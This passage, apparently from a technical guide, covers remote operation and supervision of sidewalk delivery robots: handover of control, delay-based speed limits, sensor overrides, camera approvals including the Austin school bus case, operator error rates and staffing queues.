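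Chiou and colleagues attribute the disappointing result mainly to what they call "conflict for control". When some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or struggled to get past the box, the program detected poor progress towards the original goal and switched to autonomous driving. The operators then switched back. A pause of a couple of seconds after each switch did not prevent this. Several participants said they generally trusted the program but found it intrusive.

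The switch counts fit this explanation. The program made 3.4 switches per run, and the operators made about 2.6 more than when only they could switch, which would be expected if they were often taking control back. Runs with more switches by the program also tended to take longer. The conflicts may have slowed the runs, or slower drivers may have triggered more interventions. With 12 participants, the experiment was too small to tell which.

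The conflict arose even though the program announced each switch with an aircraft alarm sound, a spoken message and a notice on the screen. The program did not account for what the operator was trying to do. Chiou and colleagues suggest predicting the operator's intention, explaining each switch, and letting either the operator or the program refuse a switch or insist on it. They also warn that switching in the middle of a manoeuvre could cause a collision.

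For a sidewalk robot, a simpler rule is probably better, one that lets the software brake or request control but not take over the steering while a person is using it. Mixed initiative could still help if the operator collapses or the connection fails, but an enabling switch and a heartbeat signal detect those events more directly than slow progress does, and a robot on a sidewalk can then simply stop.

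### Steering the robot or drawing its path

Remote driving gives the operator the most direct control, but drawing a path can be less work. Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer (2024), in *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*, compared the two with seven experts and a one-tenth-scale car on a track about 30 metres long. Each expert drove one lap with a steering wheel. In the other laps, they drew a path by clicking points on a map with a mouse or touchscreen, then set the speed with buttons while the car followed the path. The map showed the car's width along the path and marked bends that were too tight.

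The median lap took 80 seconds with the wheel, 101 with the mouse and 111 with the touchscreen. At the car's top speed of 0.35 metres per second, 30 metres takes about 86 seconds, so the wheel drivers must have been close to top speed throughout. The mouse users probably spent most of their extra time drawing the path. Nobody hit anything, but the track was wide and nothing unexpected happened on it.

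The experts preferred the mouse and ranked the wheel last. Median workload was 34 out of 100 with the mouse and 53 with the wheel. Wolf and colleagues call this difference significant, but the *p*-value they print is 0.2033, far above their threshold of 0.05. Either the figure is a misprint or the difference could easily be due to chance. The wheel's speed buttons were on the rim, where drivers could not reach them properly in bends, which may have made steering seem harder than necessary.

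Bruemmer and colleagues found a similar result in an Idaho experiment. They gave 107 visitors to a science exhibition, whose average age was 14, one minute each to find objects with a robot. Visitors performed better when the robot drove and they occasionally redirected it than when they steered it themselves. They were beginners with no practice, so the result is weak evidence about trained operators.

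For a stationary robot, drawing a path is a sensible first choice. If the connection fails, the robot can follow the path to its end and stop. Steering is more useful when the map is wrong or objects around the robot are moving. One of Wolf and colleagues' experts felt better able to react to unexpected events with the steering wheel.

### Delay and speed limits

Delay affects steering more than path drawing because an operator who is steering reacts to where the robot was a moment ago. When nothing seems to happen, the operator naturally steers further. By the time the video shows the robot turning, it has turned too far and the operator has to correct in the other direction, so the robot weaves along the pavement. Some of the experts in the miniature car experiment said network delay made driving with the wheel more demanding, though the experiment did not compare different delays.

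A rough calculation shows why a speed limit helps. With the total delay of 1.3 seconds used earlier for stopping, a robot that points 10 degrees off course at 6 km/h drifts about 38 cm sideways before the operator's correction takes effect. At 1.8 km/h, it drifts 11 cm. The highest speed that keeps the drift within the available space is

*v* = *c* / (*T* sin *θ*)

where *c* is the clearance on each side, *T* is the total delay and *θ* is the error in direction. With 15 cm of clearance, the limit is about 2.4 km/h. If the video delay grows by half a second, the limit falls to 1.7 km/h.

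The robot itself should enforce the limit and lower it when the measured delay increases. If the delay becomes too long for continuous steering, the operator can use the half-metre step from the command table and check the new picture before giving the next one.

### Collision protection and when to override it

During manual driving, collision protection should have a smaller safety margin rather than be switched off. The strongest reason for switching it off is that it may keep the robot from passing through a gap that is wide enough, but a smaller margin can solve that problem. On the Idaho robots, a function called guarded motion slowed the robot as it approached an obstacle and stopped it about 5 cm away, whatever speed the operator requested. When the robot was passing beside an obstacle, the function slowed it but did not necessarily stop it, so the operator could manoeuvre in tight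 spaces with the protection on.

The Idaho researchers also included a fully manual mode, which could be useful for pushing a door open or moving a chair. A delivery robot seldom needs to push anything, but it may need to move when its sensors are wrong. Dirt on a sensor can look like an obstacle, and a robot that stops because of it may be standing in a road. If the operator can't override the sensors, a field crew has to go out to the robot.

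Sensors can also miss real obstacles. The telepresence robot's laser scanned at only one height, so the robot sometimes hit objects that stuck out above or below that height. The operator has to keep watching the video even when the protection is on, because the sensor display can look clear when the path is blocked.

An override should disable as little as possible. The screen should first show which sensor has stopped the robot and where the obstacle appears to be. The Idaho interface marked blocked directions in red beside a picture of the wheels, and because people could overlook the marks, the joystick also resisted and vibrated. If live video clearly shows nothing is there, the operator could override only that sensor and drive half a metre at 0.3 metres per second while holding the enabling switch. Contact sensors in the bumper should stay on, and the software should record who used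 the override and why.

The low speed matters because the energy of an impact rises with the square of speed. A 38 kg robot has about 53 joules of energy at 6 km/h and 1.7 joules at 0.3 metres per second. Even at the lower speed it can trap a foot, so the operator must be able to see the whole area where the sensor reports an obstacle. If no camera covers that area, or the video has frozen, the override should not work.

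### Conditions for handing back

The software needs an accurate position for the robot before it can drive again. Its estimate may be wrong because the wheels slipped during a difficult manoeuvre or the operator drove the robot off the mapped strip of pavement. The software should compare the estimated position with what the sensors detect, and the operator should check that the position on the map matches the video. If either check finds a mismatch, the operator keeps control and drives the robot to a place where the software can locate it.

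The route must also start from the robot's new position. Otherwise, the software may send the robot back to a point the operator deliberately bypassed. The screen should show the next stretch of the new route before the operator accepts it.

The software also needs a record of what the operator intended. "Driving round an obstacle" and "moving aside to let an ambulance pass" could produce the same track on the map but require different routes afterwards. A short list of reasons is enough, along with any section of pavement the robot should avoid and for how long. Without this record, the software could keep pursuing a goal that the operator has changed, as the program did in Chiou and colleagues' experiment.

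Finally, to hand back control, the operator should stop the robot and hold the resume button. The system should not treat a centred stick or a closed window as a handback. The operator should then watch the robot's first few metres, where an error in position or route is likely to show.

### Driving round a fallen bicycle

Suppose a bicycle has fallen across the pavement and left a gap of 85 cm beside a wall. The example robot is 55 cm wide and its planner requires 20 cm of clearance on each side, so it needs a gap of 95 cm. It stops and calls for help.

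Priya opens the cameras and watches the replay. She sees the bicycle, checks that nobody is approaching and draws a path through the gap. The software rejects the path because the clearance is too small. She selects "Driving round an obstacle" and presses "Take over". The robot, which is already stationary, locks out its navigation software and reports the change, and her screen shows "You are driving". Tom opens the same robot and sees "Priya is driving". He can stop it but cannot steer.

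With 15 cm on each side, the calculated speed limit is 2.4 km/h, and Priya drives at 1.8 km/h. Halfway through, the robot stops because its laser detects an obstacle just ahead. A plastic bag hanging from the handlebars has blown into the gap. She can see the ground below the bag and the space behind it, so she overrides the laser for half a metre. The bag brushes against the lid, and the override ends. She drives clear of the bicycle and releases the enabling switch.

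The robot's position on the map matches the video, but its old route leads back to a point beside the bicycle, so the software plans a new one from the robot's current position. Priya marks the gap as blocked for an hour so that other robots avoid it, checks the new route and holds the resume button. The screen changes to "Software driving" when the robot confirms the handback, and she watches it cover the next few metres.

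If the connection had failed halfway through the gap, the robot would have braked and stayed there, because the lock would have kept its navigation software from taking control. Once Priya's lease had expired and the connection had returned, Tom could have claimed the robot, read the reason she had given and finished the manoeuvre. If the robot had relied only on a priority list and a 0.2-second timeout, the software would have regained control while the robot was between the bicycle and the wall, with its old route still loaded.

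## Checking by camera before the robot may act

In many requests for help, the robot can drive the next stretch itself, but its software or the law requires a person to look first. The robot stops, sends the operator a picture and a question, and waits. This is visual verification, a camera check by a person before the robot may act. An operator can also check afterwards, for example to see whether a customer has shut the lid, but by then any mistake has already happened.

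An operator who is steering can correct an error with the next movement of the stick, but one who approves a crossing gives a single answer that the robot acts on for several seconds. That answer has to be right when the operator gives it and remain so when the robot moves.

### Three different questions

| Question | Example | What the operator needs to see | What a wrong answer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
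| Is the way clear? | "Is anything coming along Mill Lane?" | Live video in every direction from which something could arrive | Send the robot into traffic |
| Is the robot's reading of the scene right? | "Is the grey patch ahead wet concrete?" | A close view of the object, with the robot's label on it | Remove a caution that was correct |
| Is the plan acceptable? | "May the robot use the cycle lane for 5 metres to pass a skip?" | The planned path drawn on the video, and the local rules | Allow a movement that is illegal or blocks other people |

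A sidewalk robot at a kerb usually needs an answer to the first question, while self-driving car companies rely more on the other two. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says its remote staff answer the car's specific requests for information, and the car can use or reject the answer. May Mobility's staff suggest driving choices, or approve ones the car proposes, when these may go beyond its pre-approved behaviour. The company describes this in a letter to a US senator, which is filed with a driverless truck maker's reply, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

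A single "Approve" button does not distinguish between the three questions. Suppose the robot plans to cross a road and then continue along a cycle lane. Priya looks both ways, sees no traffic and presses the button. She has judged only that the road is clear, but the robot now also has permission to use the cycle lane. The screen should show one question at a time, and the log should record which one she answered.

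### How far the operator has to see

At a crossing, the operator needs to see far enough each way to know that nothing will arrive before the robot reaches the far kerb. That distance is

*D* = *u* (*T* + (*W* + *L*) / *v*)

where *u* is the speed of the traffic, *T* is the time between the operator's last view in that direction and the robot setting off, *W* is the width of the road, *L* is the robot's length and *v* is its speed.

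The example robot is 0.7 metres long and takes 4.6 seconds to clear a seven-metre road at 6 km/h. If the video is 0.2 seconds old, the operator spends two seconds looking the other way and pressing the button, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, traffic has 6.9 seconds to approach. The operator therefore has to see about 96 metres along the road for traffic at 50 km/h, or 58 metres for traffic at 30 km/h. Both distances ignore the time the robot needs to get up to speed.

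A low camera behind a parked van shows much less than that. The screen needs a "Can't see" button for this case, because an operator who can choose only "clear" or "not clear" has to guess. When the operator presses it, the robot could move half a metre along the pavement for a better view or choose another crossing. Side-by-side views of both directions would also help, because the operator would spend less time looking away from either.

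### The age of the picture

In 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published replies from seven US self-driving vehicle companies about their remote staff in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Two of the companies, Aurora and Tesla, gave no figures. The senator's office considers this spread a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

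When an operator approves a crossing, the order in which they look matters more than an ordinary delay. The two seconds spent looking the other way account for 28 of the 96 metres that the operator has to see, while an extra quarter of a second of delay adds 3.5 metres to that distance.

Frozen video is especially dangerous because it can show an empty road after the road is no longer empty. To help the operator notice a freeze, the robot can stamp each frame with its capture time, and the screen can show the frame's age beside each view. If any view needed for the decision is more than a second old, the screen should cover that view, as it does when the connection fails, and disable the approval button. The screen must calculate the age from the frame's timestamp, because a clock drawn by the operator's computer keeps running after the video stops. The robot's clock must also agree with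 the office's. If the robot's clock is two seconds ahead, a picture that is two seconds old will look new.

### Putting the video, the map and the robot in one view

An operator with video in one window and a map in another has to work out how they fit together. *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks, 2007) describes a display that combines them in a three-dimensional scene. The robot's map forms the floor, and obstacles are raised into walls. A model of the robot, seen from above and behind, stands at the robot's actual position. The video appears on a panel in front of the model and turns with the camera, so a doorway in the video roughly lines up with the same doorway on the map.

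They compared this with a conventional display in six sets of experiments. The table gives average completion times from three of them.

| Task | People | Separate windows | Combined view | Collisions with combined view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a set route, simulated robot | 32 | 249 s | 212 s | 87% fewer |
| Follow a set route, real robot | 8 | 553 s | 270 s | 93% fewer |
| Explore a room, simulated robot | 60 | 272 s | 178 s | 66% fewer |
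| Search side corridors with a movable camera, simulated robot | 88 | 250 s | 157 s | 91% fewer |

The times and collisions for the room include only people who finished. Seventeen of the 30 people with separate windows got stuck and gave up, compared with nine of the 30 with the combined view, so the times probably understate the difference.

In another experiment, people saw the map, the video or both. In a simulated maze, they were slower with the map and video in separate windows than with the map alone. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the two windows competed for attention. With a real robot in a university corridor, people did best with both in the combined view. The combined view also made up for some network delay. When eighteen people drove with delays of 0, 0.5 and 1 second, they took about as long with the combined view as they did with separate windows and half a second less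 delay.

These people were driving, though, and none had to decide whether a robot should be allowed to move. The closest task to an approval was a search in which 18 people had to find and identify things. In simulation, they identified an average of 21.1 places with the combined view and 18.1 without it. With a real robot, the combined view did not help them find more objects or finish sooner, but they identified each object about 10% faster. The display seems to help people understand where the robot is relative to its surroundings more than it helps them recognise what they are looking at.

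A map also shows only what the robot has detected. In the simulated mazes, the software built its map from perfect information. On a street, the map may miss a low kerb or a glass door, and the combined view would show open floor there. An operator checking whether the way is clear should therefore see plain video first, then the robot's map and labels. An operator checking whether the robot's reading is right needs to see the label from the start, because that is what they are judging.

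### Previewing a movement

A robot with an arm can hit things in ways that are hard to predict from a camera picture. *Human-Supervised Semi-Autonomous Mobile Manipulators for Safely and Efficiently Executing Machine Tending Tasks* (Al-Hussaini, Thakar and colleagues, 2020) describes a wheeled robot with an arm that fetches parts from workshop machines. Operators of an earlier version complained that they could not easily tell whether its planned routes were safe. The new version simulates its plan on screen before it moves.

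The operator first has the robot scan the machine from several angles. The software combines the scans and measures how far they disagree to find where its model is unreliable, and it can warn the operator if an unreliable area is near the part. The operator then chooses a position for the gripper, and the screen shows the arm in green if the position is collision-free and in red if it isn't. After previewing the whole movement, the operator can run the plan, reject it, add intermediate points for the software to plan through, or steer the arm by hand.

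The green arm means only that the software has found no collision in its own model. If the scans missed a cable, the arm would be green and still hit it. The measure of disagreement reduces this problem but can't remove it, because several scans may miss the same thing.

Six volunteers from the researchers' laboratory used the system to fetch a part from a 3D printer. An expert took 14 minutes, while the newcomers averaged 24 minutes on their first attempt and 18 on their second. The trial measured how quickly people learned the screen, not whether they would reject a bad plan. A company that wanted to test that would have to include some bad plans.

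On a pavement, a preview could show a full-width outline of the example robot moving along its path. The operator could then see whether the robot fits and where it will end up. The preview could not show what a pedestrian will do in the meantime, so the live video has to stay beside it.

### When an approval should expire

An approval covers one request, one plan and one scene. It should lapse if the robot has moved from where it requested approval, if the software has changed the route, or if a person or vehicle that could reach the path has appeared since the operator answered. The approval also needs a time limit, perhaps three seconds from the answer to the robot setting off, because the sensors may miss a change. The robot has to make these checks itself just before it moves. The door-opening humanoid described by Calvert and colleagues similarly tests a set of entry conditions before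 each action.

May Mobility says its system has controls against executing expired commands, but it lists them under cybersecurity. Rejecting old messages prevents a replayed command from moving a car, but it does not withdraw a recent approval when a cyclist comes round the corner. To do that, the vehicle must compare the current scene with the one the operator saw.

A rule that is too strict can keep the robot at the kerb. Suppose each vehicle that could reach the crossing cancels the approval, and such vehicles appear at random, every ten seconds on average. About a quarter of approvals would lapse within three seconds. With a vehicle every four seconds, more than half would, and the operator would have to keep approving the same crossing. That road is too busy for this kind of approval, and the robot should use a crossing with traffic lights instead.

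### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented example of a wrong answer involves a car, not a sidewalk robot. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the incident. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped.

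An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle passed while it waited for a reply. The worker answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed, but there was no crash.

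The car's software was right to stop, but the worker's answer removed its reason to wait. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or said what the worker could see. One possible weakness is that the question combines two, so a "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. A flashing light can look dark in a still picture, so workers need a few seconds of video to answer a question about signals. The worker may also have seen other drivers passing the bus and inferred that they were allowed to.

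The senator's office asks whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether network delay played a part, but neither seems the most likely explanation. The office says Waymo's overseas staff may hold only a foreign licence, but this worker was in Michigan. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, which is much too short to hide a stopped bus, although the connection could have been bad that morning.

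All seven companies told the office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, said that its robotaxi would not act on guidance based on outdated video if it conflicted with reality. This helps when the vehicle can detect the danger by itself, such as a car approaching on radar. It helps much less when the software requests guidance because it is uncertain, since it is then probably too uncertain to overrule a wrong answer.

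The Austin answer was separate from a software fault that could make Waymo's cars stop for a school bus and set off again before the signals had ended. Waymo reported the fault to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, before the Austin incident. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over incidents involving school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to its filing, which the website Bot Mutiny quotes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The number that involved a remote answer is not public.

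Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News, in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that none of the Austin incidents had led to a collision and that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's. These points are relevant to the cars' overall safety, but they don't make the remote check more reliable.

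### One thousand requests a day

Suppose a fleet sends its operators 1,000 approval requests a day, of which five are unsafe, and the operators refuse 70% of the unsafe requests and 2% of the safe ones.

The operators refuse 3.5 unsafe requests on an average day and approve the other 1.5, or almost 550 a year. Most of these approvals would end without harm because a driver brakes or the robot's own sensors stop it. The operators also refuse about 20 of the 995 safe requests each day, so only 3.5 of their 23.4 daily refusals, about 15%, are correct.

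The next table compares these operators with three other invented groups.

| Operators | Unsafe requests approved per day | Safe requests refused per day | Refusals that are correct | All answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 5 | 0 | No refusals | 99.5% |
| Hurried: refuse 50% of unsafe, 0.5% of safe | 2.5 | 5 | 33% | 99.3% |
| The example: refuse 70% and 2% | 1.5 | 20 | 15% | 97.9% |
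| Very cautious: refuse 90% and 10% | 0.5 | 100 | 4% | 90.0% |

The most dangerous operators look best in the last two columns. A company that rewards staff for their share of correct answers will reward someone who presses "Go" without looking. It should measure missed dangers and needless refusals separately.

Operators also learn from what happens after they answer. A needless refusal can quickly lead to a late meal or a supervisor asking why the robot is still at the kerb, while a mistaken approval usually has no visible result. An operator who answers 100 requests in a shift gets an unsafe one about every second shift and may not notice it. In laboratory studies of visual search, people missed rare targets more often than common ones, even when they were trying to find them.

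Time pressure also encourages operators to approve. When other robots are waiting, approving is the quickest way to clear the queue, because a refused robot often sends the same request again a minute later. An operator in a hurry may look only in the direction traffic usually comes from.

Sending operators fewer requests would help. If the software could reliably identify 800 of the safe requests and handle them without a person, operators would see only the other 200, including the same five unsafe ones. At the same error rates, they would still approve 1.5 unsafe requests a day, but almost half of their refusals would be correct, and they would have five times as long for each picture. The company cannot do this where the law requires a person at every crossing.

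### Neutral questions, defaults, second reviewers and planted tests

The usual remedies are promising, but the evidence for them comes from other kinds of work, so a company should test them on its own screens.

Questions to the operator should be worded neutrally. "The road is clear, proceed?" invites a yes, whereas "What is coming from the left?", with the answers "Nothing", "Something" and "Can't see", makes the operator look before choosing. Survey researchers have long known that wording changes people's answers and that some people tend to agree with whatever is proposed. That tendency can't explain the Austin case, where the worker answered no, so a neutral question also has to ask about only one thing. "What are the bus's red lights doing?" would have been better there. The screen should also show what the robot will do after each answer, such as "Off: the car will drive on".

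The screen should not preselect an answer, and pressing Enter should do nothing. Studies of choices such as pension saving have found that many people keep the preselected option. Those people had days or weeks to decide, so the effect may be larger or smaller for an operator with five seconds. If nobody answers, the robot should not treat that as permission to act. Interiano writes that an Aurora truck whose request goes unanswered carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. A robot at a kerb can stay where it is.

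**A second reviewer.** In the example, a second person who checked every approval and also caught 70% of the dangers would cut unsafe approvals from 1.5 a day to 0.45. But that assumes the two people make unrelated mistakes. If half of the missed dangers were hidden from every camera, the second reviewer would miss those too, and about one unsafe approval a day would remain. Many breast-screening programmes have two specialists read each X-ray, and studies have generally found that the second reader finds some additional cancers. The benefit is likely to be smaller if the second person knows that the first has approved.

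Having a second reviewer check every answer nearly doubles the work and adds another 20 needless refusals a day. It makes more sense to use the second reviewer only for answers that overrule the robot's caution. In Austin, the car had stopped for what might be a school bus, so the worker's "No" would have gone to a second reviewer. A wrong "Yes" would have caused a short wait.

**Planted tests.** Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. A robot company could show its operators recorded scenes that contain a known danger. Ten tests a day among 1,000 real requests would triple the number of dangers operators see, which might make them look harder. The tests would also let the company estimate how often operators miss dangers. Ordinary logs can't provide this rate because they don't record dangers that everyone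 missed. If operators missed 90 of 300 tests in a month, the true miss rate would probably be between 25% and 35%.

The test recordings have to match the current weather and time of day, or operators will recognise them and be careful only during tests. The software must keep test answers separate from real ones so that a "Go" meant for a recording never reaches a robot at a kerb. It should also withdraw the test immediately if a real robot needs help.

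## Sharing operators among many robots

No company could afford a separate operator for each of several thousand robots, so the same few people must handle requests for approval along with blocked paths, jammed lids and lost connections. As a result, an operator who would have made the right decision may respond too late.

### Watching every robot or waiting for a call

An operator can spot problems on video that a robot's software has missed, but only while watching that robot's video. If an operator looks at each of seven robots in turn for four seconds, each robot goes unwatched for 24 seconds at a time. In that time the example robot travels 40 metres, far enough to cross a road and continue down the next street.

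Waiting for robots to call for help takes much less of the operators' time than watching them, but a robot calls only about problems it can detect. If its software has classified wet concrete as ordinary pavement, the robot won't call about it. A robot with a flat battery or no connection can't call at all.

The office's own software can raise some of the missing alarms by alerting an operator when heartbeats stop, when a robot stands still for a minute without a planned wait, or when its track leaves the approved strip. Passers-by can call a phone number on the robot to report what the software has missed. Spot checks may find some of the rest. If one person looks at each of 60 robots for ten seconds, a full round takes ten minutes, so a hidden problem has about an even chance of appearing on the screen if it lasts five minutes, but almost no chance if it ends in a collision after eight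 seconds.

Waymo relies on its cars to request help. The company told Senator Markey in a letter that a car may do so even when it could confidently proceed, and that the vast majority of requests resolve themselves before anyone answers. Early requests help when the software is uncertain, but they don't catch errors it makes with high confidence.

### Reported ratios

Few companies publish how many robots each operator handles. One interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile*, published in June 2025, estimated that one operator for every three robots was usual and that Starship was at "1 to 7 or something like that". Neither figure is a company's own count. Another interviewee's company had until recently used one operator per robot, and a third person hoped that one operator would eventually handle between 10 and 100 tasks at once.

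After the Tallinn collision, Starship said in October 2026 that nobody watches each robot constantly, but it gave no ratio of operators to robots, according to ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*. If operators take calls from the whole fleet, a ratio of "one to seven" doesn't mean that each operator has a fixed set of seven robots.

The chief executive of Coco Robotics, a US company that then had about 1,000 delivery robots, claimed in an undated interview with Asplund (*Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*) that one operator could manage several robots. The interview presents ten robots per operator as something that better autonomy would allow. The chief executive also said that somebody is always watching each robot, so Coco's ratio at that time was for a different job from the one Starship's operators did.

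Serve had roughly 2,050 robots at the end of March 2026 (Kataria, 2026, *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*). BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery, not the robot* notes that the public record does not include Serve's ratio of supervisors to robots or how often the robots need help.

Waymo said in February 2026 that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for its fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. The number of cars being driven per agent must be lower, since some are always charging or parked.

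These ratios also depend on which staff a company counts. A company with 60 robots, three operators, three people who only watch and a shift manager could report one operator per 20 robots or one employee per nine or so. The amount of human attention per hour of driving would be more informative, but companies keep that figure private too. All seven road-vehicle companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff intervene.

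### Fan-out

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can serve the fan-out. A simple estimate is

fan-out = (*A* + *H*) / *H*

where *A* is the time a robot runs alone between requests and *H* is the time it needs a person's attention. If a robot runs alone for 10 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 11. While the operator helps one robot, the other ten are driving, and by the time each of those has had its minute, the first needs help again.

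This is an upper limit because it assumes that the robots call one after another at perfect intervals. In practice, calls sometimes coincide, and sometimes no robot calls. If both times vary at random around the same averages, an operator with 11 robots is busy 84% of the time, and a robot that calls waits just over two minutes on average. With five robots, the average wait falls to 28 seconds.

The attention time must also include the time the operator takes to work out what has happened. If that adds 30 seconds per call, the fan-out drops from 11 to fewer than eight. Halving the original attention time to 30 seconds raises the fan-out from 11 to 21, as does doubling the time the robot runs alone. A better screen can therefore raise the fan-out as much as a large advance in the driving software.

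If a company calculates fan-out from its call log, poor fault detection makes the fan-out look higher, because the company counts time a robot spends driving in the wrong place as time running alone. A robot that rarely calls may therefore be failing to detect its faults.

### Three operators and 60 robots

Suppose that 60 robots each call once every 30 minutes and that a call takes one minute on average. The office receives two calls a minute, and three operators can answer three a minute. Each robot runs alone for 29 minutes between calls, so the fan-out is 30. At that fan-out, two operators could keep up on average, but they would have no spare time to catch up after several robots called together.

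Call centres estimate waiting times with a formula that the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. The share of calls that have to wait is

*P* = *B* / (*S* + *B*)

with *B* = (*a*ᶜ / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*) and *S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

Here *c* is the number of operators and *a* is the number of calls per minute multiplied by the average length of a call in minutes. With *c* = 3 and *a* = 2, *B* is 4 and *S* is 5, so four in nine calls (about 44%) have to wait. Dividing this share by the spare capacity of one call a minute gives an average wait of 0.44 minutes (about 27 seconds).

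The formula assumes that calls arrive independently and at random, that most are short and a few long, and that operators answer them in order. The average wait includes calls answered immediately. The calls that do wait reach an operator after a minute on average, and about seven an hour wait more than two minutes.

| Arrangement for 60 robots | Calls that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three operators share all calls | 44% | 27 s |
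| Four operators share all calls | 17% | 5 s |
| Three operators, each with 20 robots of their own | 67% | 2 min |
| Calls double, three operators | Nearly all | About 5 min |
| Calls double, five operators | 55% | 33 s |

Giving each operator a fixed set of robots makes the wait more than four times as long as sharing all the robots among all the operators, because one operator may have three robots calling while a colleague has none. However, operators with a fixed set get to know their robots and streets. Waymo's letter describes a shared pool that agents return to after each request.

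If calls double, four arrive each minute, but three operators can still answer only three. The queue grows, and Erlang's formula gives no average wait. In practice the growth slows because waiting robots make no new calls. At three answers a minute, each of the 60 robots gets help once every 20 minutes. In that time it drives for 14 minutes, waits for five and receives help for one, so about 15 robots are waiting at any moment.

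### Who gets the next call

Some Haifa interviewees described a queue on an "administrator" screen, from which a person assigns each call to an operator. At other companies, software matches the robot to an operator. Tesla told Senator Markey that its staff can connect to a vehicle only when the software assigns it to them. Automatic assignment is quicker and stops operators from leaving difficult calls to others.

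Sending calls to specialists can lengthen the wait. Waymo's agents answer only the kinds of request they are certified to handle, and a separate US team deals with collisions and the police. Specialists make sense for rare and serious events. But if each of the three operators in the example handled a different common type of call, with equal demand for each type, the average wait would again be two minutes. Operators should therefore be able to answer all the common types of call.

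The order of the queue should depend on what could happen while each robot waits. A possible injury, or a robot standing on a road or rail track, comes first. Robots blocking a wheelchair or a doorway come next, followed by those with a customer waiting, and then those standing harmlessly at the side of a wide pavement. A robot that can't establish its position should rank as if it were in the road. Within the lower groups, the number of orders on board also matters because Coco's new robot has up to six compartments for different customers, according to Semafor's *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*.

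Giving urgent calls priority delays the other robots only slightly if few calls are urgent. If one call in ten in the 60-robot example goes to the front of the queue, without interrupting calls already being handled, the average wait for urgent calls falls from 27 seconds to under ten, while the average for the others rises by about two seconds. If half of all calls count as urgent, the urgent ones wait 13 seconds and the rest wait 40. A company therefore has to keep calls about late meals out of the urgent group.

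Even ten seconds is too long for a robot in front of traffic to wait for an operator. The software could interrupt an operator who is answering a query from a robot at the kerb, but should never interrupt one who is driving another robot across a road. The robot that loses its operator should stay paused and remain at the front of the queue. Low-priority calls should also move up the queue as they age, or a robot could be left outside a shop for an hour on a busy evening.

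### Switching between robots

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge is a demanding example of one person working with several robots. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes the walking and flying robots that the team used in the 2021 final. The robots had 60 minutes to find up to 40 objects, such as backpacks and mannequins, and report each object's type and position to within five metres.

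The CERBERUS team made its robots independent enough to explore without constant direction, while one human supervisor gave high-level commands. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar approach by another team, MARBLE. MARBLE's supervisor could send a robot to a chosen point, call it home, stop it, or tell it to drop a radio relay. The robots shared maps and continued exploring outside radio range.

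Commands such as "return home" reduce switching because the supervisor can give one and move on to another robot, whereas remote driving keeps the operator with the same robot until the manoeuvre ends. Supervision also included work unrelated to driving. For example, MARBLE's supervisor could check a picture of each object and correct its type or position before submitting it. At 30 seconds each, checking 40 objects would take a third of the hour.

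The competition shows that one person can direct a mixed team of robots, but it is weak evidence for how many robots one operator can supervise on city streets. When a robot waited underground for the supervisor's attention, its team lost time and perhaps points, but there was no traffic around the robot. The score also did not measure how long the supervisor needed to understand each robot's situation after switching to it.

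Operators of delivery robots have this problem too, because they start each call without knowing what the robot did a minute earlier. If finding out adds 20 seconds to every one-minute call in the 60-robot example, Erlang's formula gives an average wait of more than three minutes instead of 27 seconds. The true figure would be lower, because waiting robots make no new calls, but the increase would still be large. The operators were already busy two-thirds of the time, and the extra 20 seconds per call takes up most of their remaining free time.

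The screen can shorten this step by opening on the camera that shows the problem, with the replay and the last operator's note beside it. If a robot calls for help again within a few minutes, the software should first offer the call to the operator who helped it before, if that operator is free. Otherwise someone else should take the call, because waiting would usually take longer than explaining the situation to a new operator.

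Coco's chief executive said that its software moves operators between orders and countries to fill quiet periods. But an operator who switches from a robot in Los Angeles to one in Helsinki also has to adjust to different traffic rules and possibly another language. The screen should show the country and its main local rules before the operator can give a command.

### Observers and operators

Some control centres divide the work. One Haifa interviewee described an observer who only watches, an operator who can act, and a shift manager above both. In other companies, one person does everything. An interviewee described someone responsible for seven robots who receives an alert about one of them and deals with that robot directly.

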